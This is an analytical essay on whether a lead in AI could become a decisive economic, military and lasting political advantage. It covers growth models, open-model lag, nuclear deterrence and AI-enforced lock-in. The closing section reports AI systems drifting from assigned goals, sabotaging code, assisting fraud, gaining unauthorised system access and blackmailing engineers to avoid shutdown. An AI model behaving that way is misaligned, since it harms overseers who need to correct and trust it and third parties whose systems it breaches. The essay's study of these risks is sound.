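Forethought's equation treats an economy as a single number. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) separates a leader's advantage into better AI technology, wider use of AI in the economy (deployment) and more hardware to run it on. Sytsma works out when a head start becomes a decisive economic advantage, a lead that reinforces itself until the follower cannot restore the balance. Sytsma does not claim that such an advantage is permanent or lets the leader coerce anyone.

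Call the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware T, D and H, and the income gap Y. Each is a logarithm, so zero means parity and 4.6 means that the leader has a hundred times as much. Once the head start is over, the gaps change at these rates:

T′ = λ₁T + β·min(D, H)

D′ = ρT + λ₂D − τ·max(D − H, 0)

H′ = μY + λ₃H

The λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. If λ₁ is −0.14, the technology gap halves every five years as the follower copies and catches up. If λ₁ is positive, the gap widens because better AI helps the leader build still better AI. The other terms describe how the gaps affect one another. The leader learns from using its AI (β), better AI encourages wider use (ρ), extra income pays for more hardware (μ), and a shortage of hardware limits deployment (τ).

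When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and βρ is smaller than λ₁λ₂. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each halve in five years if neither affected the other, so that λ₁λ₂ is about 0.02. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.2, the product is 0.04 and any head start grows, even though technology leaks to the follower at the same rate. When hardware is scarce, the leader can still pull away by spending its extra income on chips and learning from what it runs on them, and it does if βμ is larger than λ₁(λ₃ + μ).

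Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma picked them at random from wide ranges in 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months. The leader ended at least a hundred times as rich as the follower in 39% to 62% of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. About a fifth of the runs converged, regardless of the head start. In the rest, the gap was growing but still small, with the leader on average about 30% richer after 20 years.

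Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included AI that improves AI, represented by a positive λ₁. In 80 of the remaining 82, the leader pulled away by reinvesting its income in hardware. In the other two, the feedback between using AI and improving it was enough to produce the gap.

These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. Sytsma let λ₁ take any value between −0.30 and 0.50 with equal likelihood, which meant that a self-reinforcing technology gap was built into about five runs in eight. Nearly four in five of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about one in eighteen of the rest. Sytsma based the upper limit of 0.50 on the assumption that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, and that a quarter of the extra speed would remain exclusive to the leader after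 the follower had copied what it could. If less remained exclusive, fewer runs would diverge.

The ranges for β and ρ, both 0 to 1, are even more speculative, and Sytsma says these effects have no empirical precedent. In the example with five-year halving times, about 90% of randomly chosen pairs of β and ρ values would make the gap grow if hardware were plentiful.

Some other assumptions also favour the leader. In the model, AI can replace human workers perfectly, so a country never runs short of useful work for more AI. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix and finds that the feedback is weaker while people do much of the work, though the gap can still grow. The model's parameters are also constant. Sytsma notes that if followers copied faster the further they fell behind, a gap that would otherwise grow without limit would settle at a very large but finite size.

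The model also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their owners want. A leader that had to stop repeatedly to check whether its AI was deceiving it would gain less from each improvement. The model includes only two blocs, so followers cannot combine their efforts.

Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The stronger of two packages of measures would restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and hinder its efforts to build more capacity. The strongest version of this package prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of runs without self-improving AI. In runs with self-improving AI, it prevented the gap in under 12% of cases and otherwise delayed it by little more than a year. Acting sooner raised the success rate in these runs to about 25%, and Sytsma concludes that acting early generally matters more than acting forcefully.

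This seems to support now-or-never reasoning, but early and forceful measures still failed about three times in four in the case A fears most. The hundredfold gap in that case took about ten years to appear on average, whereas A believes it has two years.

### How far behind the followers are

The model doesn't settle whether technology gaps tend to close, but researchers can measure how far followers trail today. They usually compare closed models, which companies run on their own computers, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Because the best open-weight model is Chinese, the comparison is also a rough measure of the gap between the United States and China.

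On 3 December 2026 that model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on a general index of capability 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until the next release, so the figure depends on when it is measured.

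The research group Epoch AI puts the typical lag of open models since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months. But *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

The trend is also unclear. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the lag shrank from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. Among the major releases Raschka lists, the lag at launch has ranged from 64 to 175 days since 2024, with no obvious direction. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so if B keeps its best AI for its own researchers, A is further behind than it looks.

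The gap in computing power is much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres. The estimate is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

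Despite this, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders, partly by using American technology. In *AI*, a newsletter post on China's shrinking access to that technology, Parekh (2026) lists three ways they do this: using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, and training their own models on the outputs of American ones.

The rented chips alone may provide far more computing power than anything at Horinger. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, China's remote access to foreign computing is equivalent to about a million H100s this year and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast dates from October, and Parekh reports that Washington and the American AI companies moved to block all three routes in November. Ahmed (2026), in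 *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

The coming year will therefore give some evidence of how much China's position depended on copying. If the lag stays near three months after these routes close, Chinese researchers must be discovering much of what they need themselves or stealing it. If the lag grows to nine months, Forethought's doubt that a government could stop copying will look weaker.

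Followers who copy may also never fully catch up. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models take on more valuable tasks while open ones learn the old tasks. Its post *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models may gain a clear advantage by training directly on their users' feedback. That advantage would be a real-world example of Sytsma's β, and a follower with few users could not easily copy it.

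### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI already improved AI quickly enough to make λ₁ positive, progress at the leading companies should be accelerating. One measure of progress is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for the loss of 13 of its models on the company's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

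gw (2026) gives an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a large stock of unused computing power at the same time. A burst of that kind would end once the backlog was used up.

Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise solving problems. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and gave the same warning about what they leave out.

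Broader indices do not show the sudden change of early 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the evaluation group METR has suggested, as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use longer answers.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies introduced models trained to reason at length. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about a factor of two, more than a year apart. If AI were doing more and more of the research, we would expect the same company to speed up repeatedly. Anthropic may have adopted later what OpenAI had already learned to do, in which case Anthropic was catching up.

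Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. That may soon change. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of new training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. The evidence so far shows that progress is faster than in 2023, but not that AI research has begun to sustain its own acceleration.

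### What a few months could be worth

A short lag could still become a decisive gap if progress accelerated enough. In a 2019 post that Sytsma discusses, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one actor could gain a decisive advantage even if technology improved gradually.

By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.74 times as long as the models behind them can. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would make the tasks about 21 times as long, and if it fell to a week, more than 500,000 times as long.

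In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines how far such an acceleration could go. He starts from a standard model in which the amount of AI labour equals computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency. That labour makes the AI more efficient, which provides more labour. Efficiency grows faster than exponentially if the benefit of adding researchers outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

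Computing power would matter more in this world than it does now. Suppose research speed grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, because they get in each other's way. A country with 25 times its rival's computing power and equally efficient AI would still do research five times as fast. China's shortage of chips may have set it back only a few months so far because human researchers still do so much of the work.

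In Forethought's equation, growth becomes infinite at a finite date, but growth can be faster than exponential without doing so. Ord describes an intermediate kind, in which the logarithm of capability grows exponentially. Gaps can still become huge. If two AI programmes start at 4 and 2 on some scale, and the logarithm of each grows by a factor of about 2.7 every period, the leader's twofold advantage becomes 6.6-fold after one period, 168-fold after two and about 1.1 million-fold after three.

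Ord argues that the time needed to build one generation of AI and use it to build the next limits how fast capability can grow. Capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, and growth faster than exponential would probably end once developers could no longer shorten it. If a generation took at least a month, B could complete at most about three in the 93 days by which Kimi trailed. Three generations would put B 8 times ahead of A if each doubled capability, or 1,000 times ahead if each multiplied it by ten.

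B would then have to turn that advantage into something lasting before A reached the same point. Forethought works through a case in which one company has a nine-month monopoly on the best AI and owns a trillion dollars' worth of machines and buildings. If these doubled every month, they would be worth 512 trillion dollars after nine months, more than the roughly 400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. To overtake the rest of the world in only 93 days, they would have to double about every 11 days. Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, though it might double faster after an intelligence explosion. At one doubling a year, B's capital would grow by about a fifth before A caught up. B might do better to spend the 93 days lengthening the lag, by buying up the world's AI chips or hacking A's computers.

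## Could rivals still defend themselves with nuclear weapons?

Even if B produced most of the world's output, it would not be dominant as long as A kept a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike.

### Contests of strength and contests of risk

In an essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon credits the economist Thomas Schelling with seeing that nuclear weapons, unlike earlier weapons, let a state destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. Before they existed, a country as poor as North Korea would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another great power. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy said the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, which is ten times the gap Sytsma looked for in simulations. The two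 allies still cannot make North Korea give way on issues it cares about.

North Korea is an imperfect test because its conventional missiles also threaten Seoul, and because it avoided invasion for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006.

Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which the stronger side can throw the other even if it cares less about winning. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose B has a larger economy than A, and each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If A values its independence at 300 and B values conquering A at 50, A will accept a risk of up to 30% and B no more than 5%, so A should win. If they are arguing over trade terms worth 10 to A and 50 to B, A will accept a risk of only 1%, so B should win. B's larger economy doesn't help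 it in either auction, and may even be a handicap because it gives B more to lose.

Better conventional weapons would still be useful to B. Fearon expects AI to help states seize marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He doubts that AI would let them take large amounts of territory from a nuclear power.

### The case that superintelligence would be decisive

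Leopold Aschenbrenner disagrees. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* published in June 2024, he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a short lead in AI could become a lead of decades in weapons.

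But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat is evidence only of what B could do below the nuclear level. B might win every conventional battle and cyber contest while A remained capable of nuclear retaliation against B's cities. B would have a strategic monopoly, and could impose its terms on A in every dispute, only if it could also take away that capability. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise say in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined nuclear deterrents, and did so quickly, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement.

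Aschenbrenner thinks rivals could not defend themselves with nuclear weapons. He expects the leader in AI to be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, shoot down whatever survives, and perhaps disable the weapons remotely by some method nobody has thought of yet.

### Finding and destroying hidden forces

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Russia and China also move missiles on large trucks to make them harder to find. AI could help locate both by combining faint signals from many sensors and by searching satellite images much faster than human analysts can.

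*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines, and before the last one first deployed, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what the submarine's designers could have expected at the end of its life. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick which concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years, but in the OpenAI scenario, 20 years of research would take two.

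But B would have to build and place the sensors as well as invent them, and A could respond without advanced AI. It could use decoys, jam signals, play submarine recordings underwater, hang netting over roads or drive its launchers faster. Fearon relays Andrew Lim's suggestion that countries worried about their missile submarines being detected in the ocean could keep them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

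B's main difficulty is that it must destroy almost everything at once. Suppose A has 100 hidden launchers and submarines, and B has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, B has only about a 37% chance of destroying all 100. To raise that to 90%, it needs about a 99.9% chance against each. A single surviving submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

The chances of finding each submarine might not be independent. If success depended on one new sensor, B would tend to find either all the submarines or hardly any. Both a perfect strike and a disastrous one would then be more likely than the calculation suggests, and B could not run a trial to learn which to expect. Fearon regards this inability to test the strike as a basic limit. Air traffic control is also very complex, but its operators can learn from each day's flights. Nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another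 country's entire nuclear force, and a simulation is only as good as its assumptions about what the other side is hiding.

Fearon also draws on Edward Geist, who argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining all the sensor data may be computationally intractable, meaning no possible computer could do it in a useful time. In a 2025 paper, Geist and Alvin Moon look more generally for limits that computational complexity and the laws of physics would place on any AI. Fearon gives a simple example of missing information: if a general chooses a plan of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice. Similarly, if A hid ten launchers at random, each in one of four hiding places of its own, there would be over a million possible arrangements, and thinking harder would not reveal the right one. B could still watch the launchers move, though, or hit all forty sites.

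Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist. His caution seems right, because a problem that is intractable in general can be easy in a particular case, especially if the other side is careless. A better reason for doubt is the need to be nearly certain without a rehearsal, which remains even if B's computers can do the calculations.

### Shooting down what survives

B would not need a perfect first strike if it could intercept the missiles that survived it. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles. He also imagines robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

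Defending a continent is much harder. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who appeared on the podcast with Winter-Levy, said the United States would have less than 30 minutes to track and destroy missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. Decoys cost less than interceptors, and attackers can use missiles that change course unpredictably. According to Winter-Levy, Washington is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs delivered in other ways, such as by the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing.

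Much of the defender's disadvantage comes from cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, and gives an example in which the interceptor costs $100,000 while the other side's missile still costs $1 million.

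The example requires a hundredfold saving. If the saving were only tenfold, the interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and A could still add cheap decoys. Even a tenfold saving looks ambitious on Pimpale's own evidence. Two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, spend between 31% and 51% of their money on production. If AI made all their research and administration free, their costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale expects production to become cheaper too, because design and testing account for most of the price of many components.

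B could also win the contest by being much richer than A. If it were a hundred times as rich, it could pay ten times as much for each interceptor as A paid for each missile and still spend a much smaller share of its income. If the interceptors worked, a widening economic lead could therefore weaken A's deterrent even if their relative cost never changed.

A first strike and missile defences are much more dangerous together than separately. Suppose A has 300 warheads. If B destroys 95% of them in a first strike, 15 remain, and if its defences stop 90% of those, an average of 1.5 get through. The chance that at least one gets through is still about 79%. Whether that is enough to deter B is a political question on which experts disagree. Most academic specialists think a leader would find the loss of even a few cities unacceptable. American policy has long given more weight to limiting the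 damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If B's leaders took that view, A would need more than a handful of surviving weapons to feel safe.

### Attacking command systems

B might instead try to stop A from ordering retaliation. It could attack the networks that detect a launch, inform A's leaders and carry their orders. The US networks consist of more than 150 separate systems. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to undermine them, and also the most uncertain.

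Fearon replies that A can isolate the networks more thoroughly and protect its radio messages with printed tables of random codes. If A uses each table only once, even a computer with unlimited power cannot break the code, because every message of the same length fits the intercepted signal equally well. B could still jam the signal, steal the tables or corrupt the people who hold them. Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could reliably brainwash or extort the people who run such a system, though he doubts nuclear weapons would then be the main worry.

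Disabling the networks would also be temporary, so B would have to destroy the weapons before A restored contact. Some weapons might be launched without contact. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

Evidence from 2026 makes the cyber threat more credible but doesn't show that an attack would succeed. Anthropic's Mythos model showed that AI can find unknown flaws in software. Pimpale thinks this skill could help an attacker confuse or delay a warning system, or make its operators doubt it, but considers hacking one outright unlikely. That judgement dates from June and may become outdated. Pruet and colleagues use cybersecurity to illustrate how quickly AI can improve in a narrow area.

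Still, an attacker of nuclear networks has to guess at secret designs, whereas an AI looking for flaws in ordinary software can usually examine a copy and keep trying until something works. The attacker may also have to stay hidden inside the system for months, and cannot test its malware on the real target without seeming to start a war. Defenders can use AI to find and repair the same flaws. Nobody outside a few governments knows how many flaws there are, so public evidence cannot settle whether such an attack would succeed.

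A partly successful hack would matter more against some forces than others. Missiles in silos may have to launch before the attack arrives, perhaps within ten minutes, so they could be destroyed after even a short delay. A submarine that B has not found can wait for days. If A is worried about hacking, it therefore has good reason to rely less on quick warning and more on weapons that can survive without it.

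### How much can anyone foresee?

These countermeasures all address methods that people have already imagined. Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". On this view, people who debate whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas who wonder how humans could defeat them and think of bigger muscles but not of a rifle.

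The analogy is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that deterrence will survive, but it doesn't show that a method of disarming A exists. It is also misleading in one respect, because humans could test their rifles, while B's leaders would have to risk their cities on an AI's assurance that an untested plan, which they might not understand, would work. Lalwani asks whether an American president would simply believe a report that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The less people can foresee about superintelligence, the harder it is for them to check such a claim.

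This restraint depends on people making the decision, because their doubts would not hold back an AI that had escaped their control. It could also weaken over time, since B's leaders might come to trust the AI after several years of correct advice.

The outcome probably depends on whether B advances faster than A adapts. Winter-Levy says American forces tracked Soviet submarines well for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but never well enough to disarm it. An intelligence explosion could leave A vulnerable in this way for longer. But B would still need time to turn ideas into factories, weapons and trained crews, and A might see some of that work in progress.

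### What A stands to lose if its deterrent survives

If A had a secure nuclear deterrent, it would lose most lesser disputes but keep its independence, so B's dominance would be incomplete however long it lasted. Suppose this reduces A's yearly loss from 10 to 3. The table also includes a deterrent that has a 2% chance each year of failing permanently, after which A loses 10 a year.

| A's deterrent | Total loss at r = 3% | Total loss at r = 0.1% |
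|---|---|---|
| None | 333 | 10,000 |
| Secure forever | 100 | 3,000 |
| 2% yearly chance of failing | 193 | 9,667 |

With a secure deterrent, a war that caused A losses of 100 would at best break even for the 3% state, even if it were certain to prevent B's dominance. The patient state would need about a 3% chance of success instead of 1%. A's losses in a war against another nuclear power would probably be much higher than 100, which raises both thresholds. A secure deterrent would most benefit governments that treat the end of their independence as a single overwhelming loss, because it prevents that loss.

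In the last row, however, a deterrent that lasts 50 years on average removes more than two fifths of the loss for the 3% state but almost none of it for the patient state. To reassure a government that cares about the distant future, the deterrent would have to last about as long as B's lead.

### Why unfounded fear could still cause a war

A state will act on what it believes about its nuclear deterrent, and that belief may be wrong. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller and Brundage warn that a state could attack because it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its weapons, even if the rival could never do so. Katzke and Futerman think such a state might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, hoping that the war would not escalate. Some strategists even propose regularly using the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking a strategic monopoly.

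Fearon considers a planned first strike by the stronger side unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues agree that even unjustified fears could make states quick to strike.

A's precautions to protect its deterrent can also be dangerous. A might let junior officers launch missiles in case B cuts off A's leaders, drive mobile launchers faster and have more accidents, or hand more decisions to AI to respond sooner. Horowitz (2026) expects states that trust their second-strike capability to be less likely to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

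A state that thinks it still has time to respond has less reason to attack. Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI's benefits appear gradually, the side that is behind has no strong motive to strike first, whereas an abrupt improvement could give it one. B could try to reassure A by leaving A's deterrent alone. A could probably verify that B had not filled the oceans with sensors or built a huge missile shield, but B would find it much harder to prove that it had not trained an AI to find A's submarines in data B already collects.

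## Would a dominant order, once established, decay from within?

If B disarmed A, no foreign enemy could threaten B, and its dominance would end only if something went wrong internally. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could prevent even that. They think an institution run by AI could pursue almost any goal its founders chose for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

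### Keeping a goal alive

Founders have always had to rely on successors who may misread or ignore their wishes. A constitution may require the state to preserve democracy, but once its drafters are dead, nobody can ask them how this applies to a technology they never imagined. With AGI, founders could also leave behind a mind to consult. They might train an AI system on long conversations about what they meant, including the awkward cases, or even digitally copy one of their own brains.

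When a new problem came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, describe the situation and ask for a ruling. A fresh copy has had no time to drift, but the description might still sway it. To guard against this, the institution would start many copies, give them the facts and arguments in different orders, and let them compare their answers. If the copies could not agree, the institution could choose a clearly safe option, even if it was not the best, and keep its other systems away from the argument that had caused the disagreement.

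Other AI systems would carry out the rulings. They would have to keep learning about the world, which might change their goals, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting them to a state the institution has already tested. Less experienced copies would supervise those that had to go longer without a reset. Testers would also put the systems through simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

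The last step is to keep anyone else from interfering. The argument here assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so it applies only after B has outgrown its rivals and neutralised their weapons. The institution could survive any local disaster by keeping spare copies of everything it needed around the Earth. It would also have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space, if necessary by assigning an AI to watch every person.

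Using AI to monitor everyone would be expensive at first. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent enough computing power to roughly match a human brain. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. But the price of computing has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold every decade. Even at the slowest of these rates, the cost would fall to about $20 trillion a year after twenty years, and AGI would probably have made the world much richer by then.

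### What used to bring governments down

Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why governments have not lasted, and explain how each might disappear. One is foreign intervention, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Outsiders can also unsettle a country without invading it. Japan, for example, had almost completely given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreign powers to threaten it.

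Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors have ideas of their own. AI systems would not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing too. It is unclear how much this would matter. Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer without ageing, which suggests that something else usually ends a dictator's rule first.

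New technologies have often favoured new values. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once nothing important remained to invent. It might end sooner if B were so strong that no invention could help a powerless group overcome it.

Rebels have overthrown governments, often because soldiers or police joined them or stood aside. If loyal AI did the work of soldiers and police, rebels would have nobody to win over.

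These explanations show that past instability is weak evidence about a world with AGI. But nearly all of them assume either that the AI is loyal or that B is already dominant, so they are only as strong as those assumptions.

### Protecting the data

Storing the goal is the easiest part. Digital error correction keeps several copies of information so a computer can detect damage and repair it. In an online reply to a reader, Finnveden works out how many copies would keep a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden assumes that each stored bit, a 0 or a 1, has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance per day of flipping because of cosmic rays or other faults. Once a day, the computer compares all the copies of each bit and resets them to the majority value. It loses the true value only if most of the copies flip on the same day.

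| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any given bit has only a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | About two million of the petabyte's 8 million billion bits are wrong |
| 5 | There is about a 99.99% chance that every bit is right |

Two extra copies make so much difference because the chance that three particular copies all flip on the same day is the chance for a single copy, cubed.

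Finnveden adds backup sites to guard against earthquakes and careless deletions. Suppose each of five sites has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its data on any given day and needs a day to replace it. The chance that at least one site has the data at all times for a billion years is about 99.96%. The scheme takes 25 times the original storage space, which is a small amount for the minds of a few decision-makers but would be a heavy burden for all the data a civilisation produces.

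The chances multiply only if the failures are independent. A world war, or a faulty update sent to every site, could destroy all five sets at once. If such an event happened once every 10,000 years on average, B could expect 100,000 of them in a billion years. Finnveden also assumes a functioning civilisation that can supply electricity and new hardware. Under these assumptions, random damage would add almost nothing to the hazard rate h, the yearly chance that B's dominance ends, but h could still be high for other reasons.

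### From ten years to forever

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The title refers to effects that could easily have turned out otherwise but last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future. An AGI could produce such effects by enforcing a constitution and regularly consulting its own original version, which he compares to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Rulers who lived indefinitely could also produce them. If Stalin could have copied his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself. Rulers might also reduce their need for secret police to almost nothing by designing subjects who approve of them.

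MacAskill thinks a division of power could become permanent even if nobody ruled the world. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles one first can keep it. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. But easy defence would also protect any systems that A held, so B might permanently hold a larger share without permanently dominating A.

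B would not need a perfect system at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for only ten years, use that time to secure it for another 20, then for another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the leaders had a 5% chance of failure in each period, they would have about a 70% chance of lasting more than 1,000 years and a 25% chance of lasting more than a billion. With a 5% chance of failure every decade instead, they would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have a good chance of lasting forever, they would have to keep reducing the risk per period. If it started at 5% and halved each time, their chance would be about 90%.

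This makes A's problem harder, because B's power could become irreversible while it still looked temporary. However, B would also be easiest to dislodge in the early periods, so A might have later opportunities to act if it kept some means of doing so.

Path-dependence is also a weaker claim than permanent dominance. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have shaped the very distant future, if their liberal values end up in the institutions that AGI enforces. That could happen even if the United States had lost its lead long before.

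### Would the AI systems stay loyal?

Storing a goal perfectly does not help B if the AI systems that should pursue it have different goals or cannot do the job. Majority voting protects data because each copy is damaged independently, but errors of judgement may not be independent. If five AI systems each had an independent 1% chance of misjudging a case, a majority would be wrong in only about one in 100,000 cases. If they all shared one flaw from their training, they could vote unanimously for the wrong answer in 1% of cases.

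Finnveden and colleagues rely on supervision and testing to catch shared flaws. They are less certain of this part of their argument than of the parts about storing information and preventing disruption, because they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift.

One system's drift can also spread to the next. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave AI agents a simulated fund to manage and told them to maximise profit, while other messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. All the newer models they tested, mostly from 2025, kept to the goal for 30 rounds. The researchers then had them take over from an older, weaker model that had already drifted. After reading the record of its decisions, some of the newer models drifted further in the same direction, while others recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted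 drift across the tests. These results support the advice to bring in fresh copies, but a fresh copy has to learn what happened before it took over, and reading that record may cause it to drift too.

More recent models still misbehave in other ways. In experiments reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

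Developers are working on the problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its safety training after earlier models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In August 2026, Anthropic reported early success in using AI to correct such failures automatically, but it had not tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and B would need them to survive much more than that.

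None of these developers was trying to build AI that would keep one goal for centuries. A dominant institution could spend decades on the problem, use slow and expensive methods, and ban AI that was more capable but less reliable. Today's failures are therefore weak evidence about what is eventually possible. They are more relevant to the years just after B wins the race, when it would have to depend on AI it had built in a hurry.

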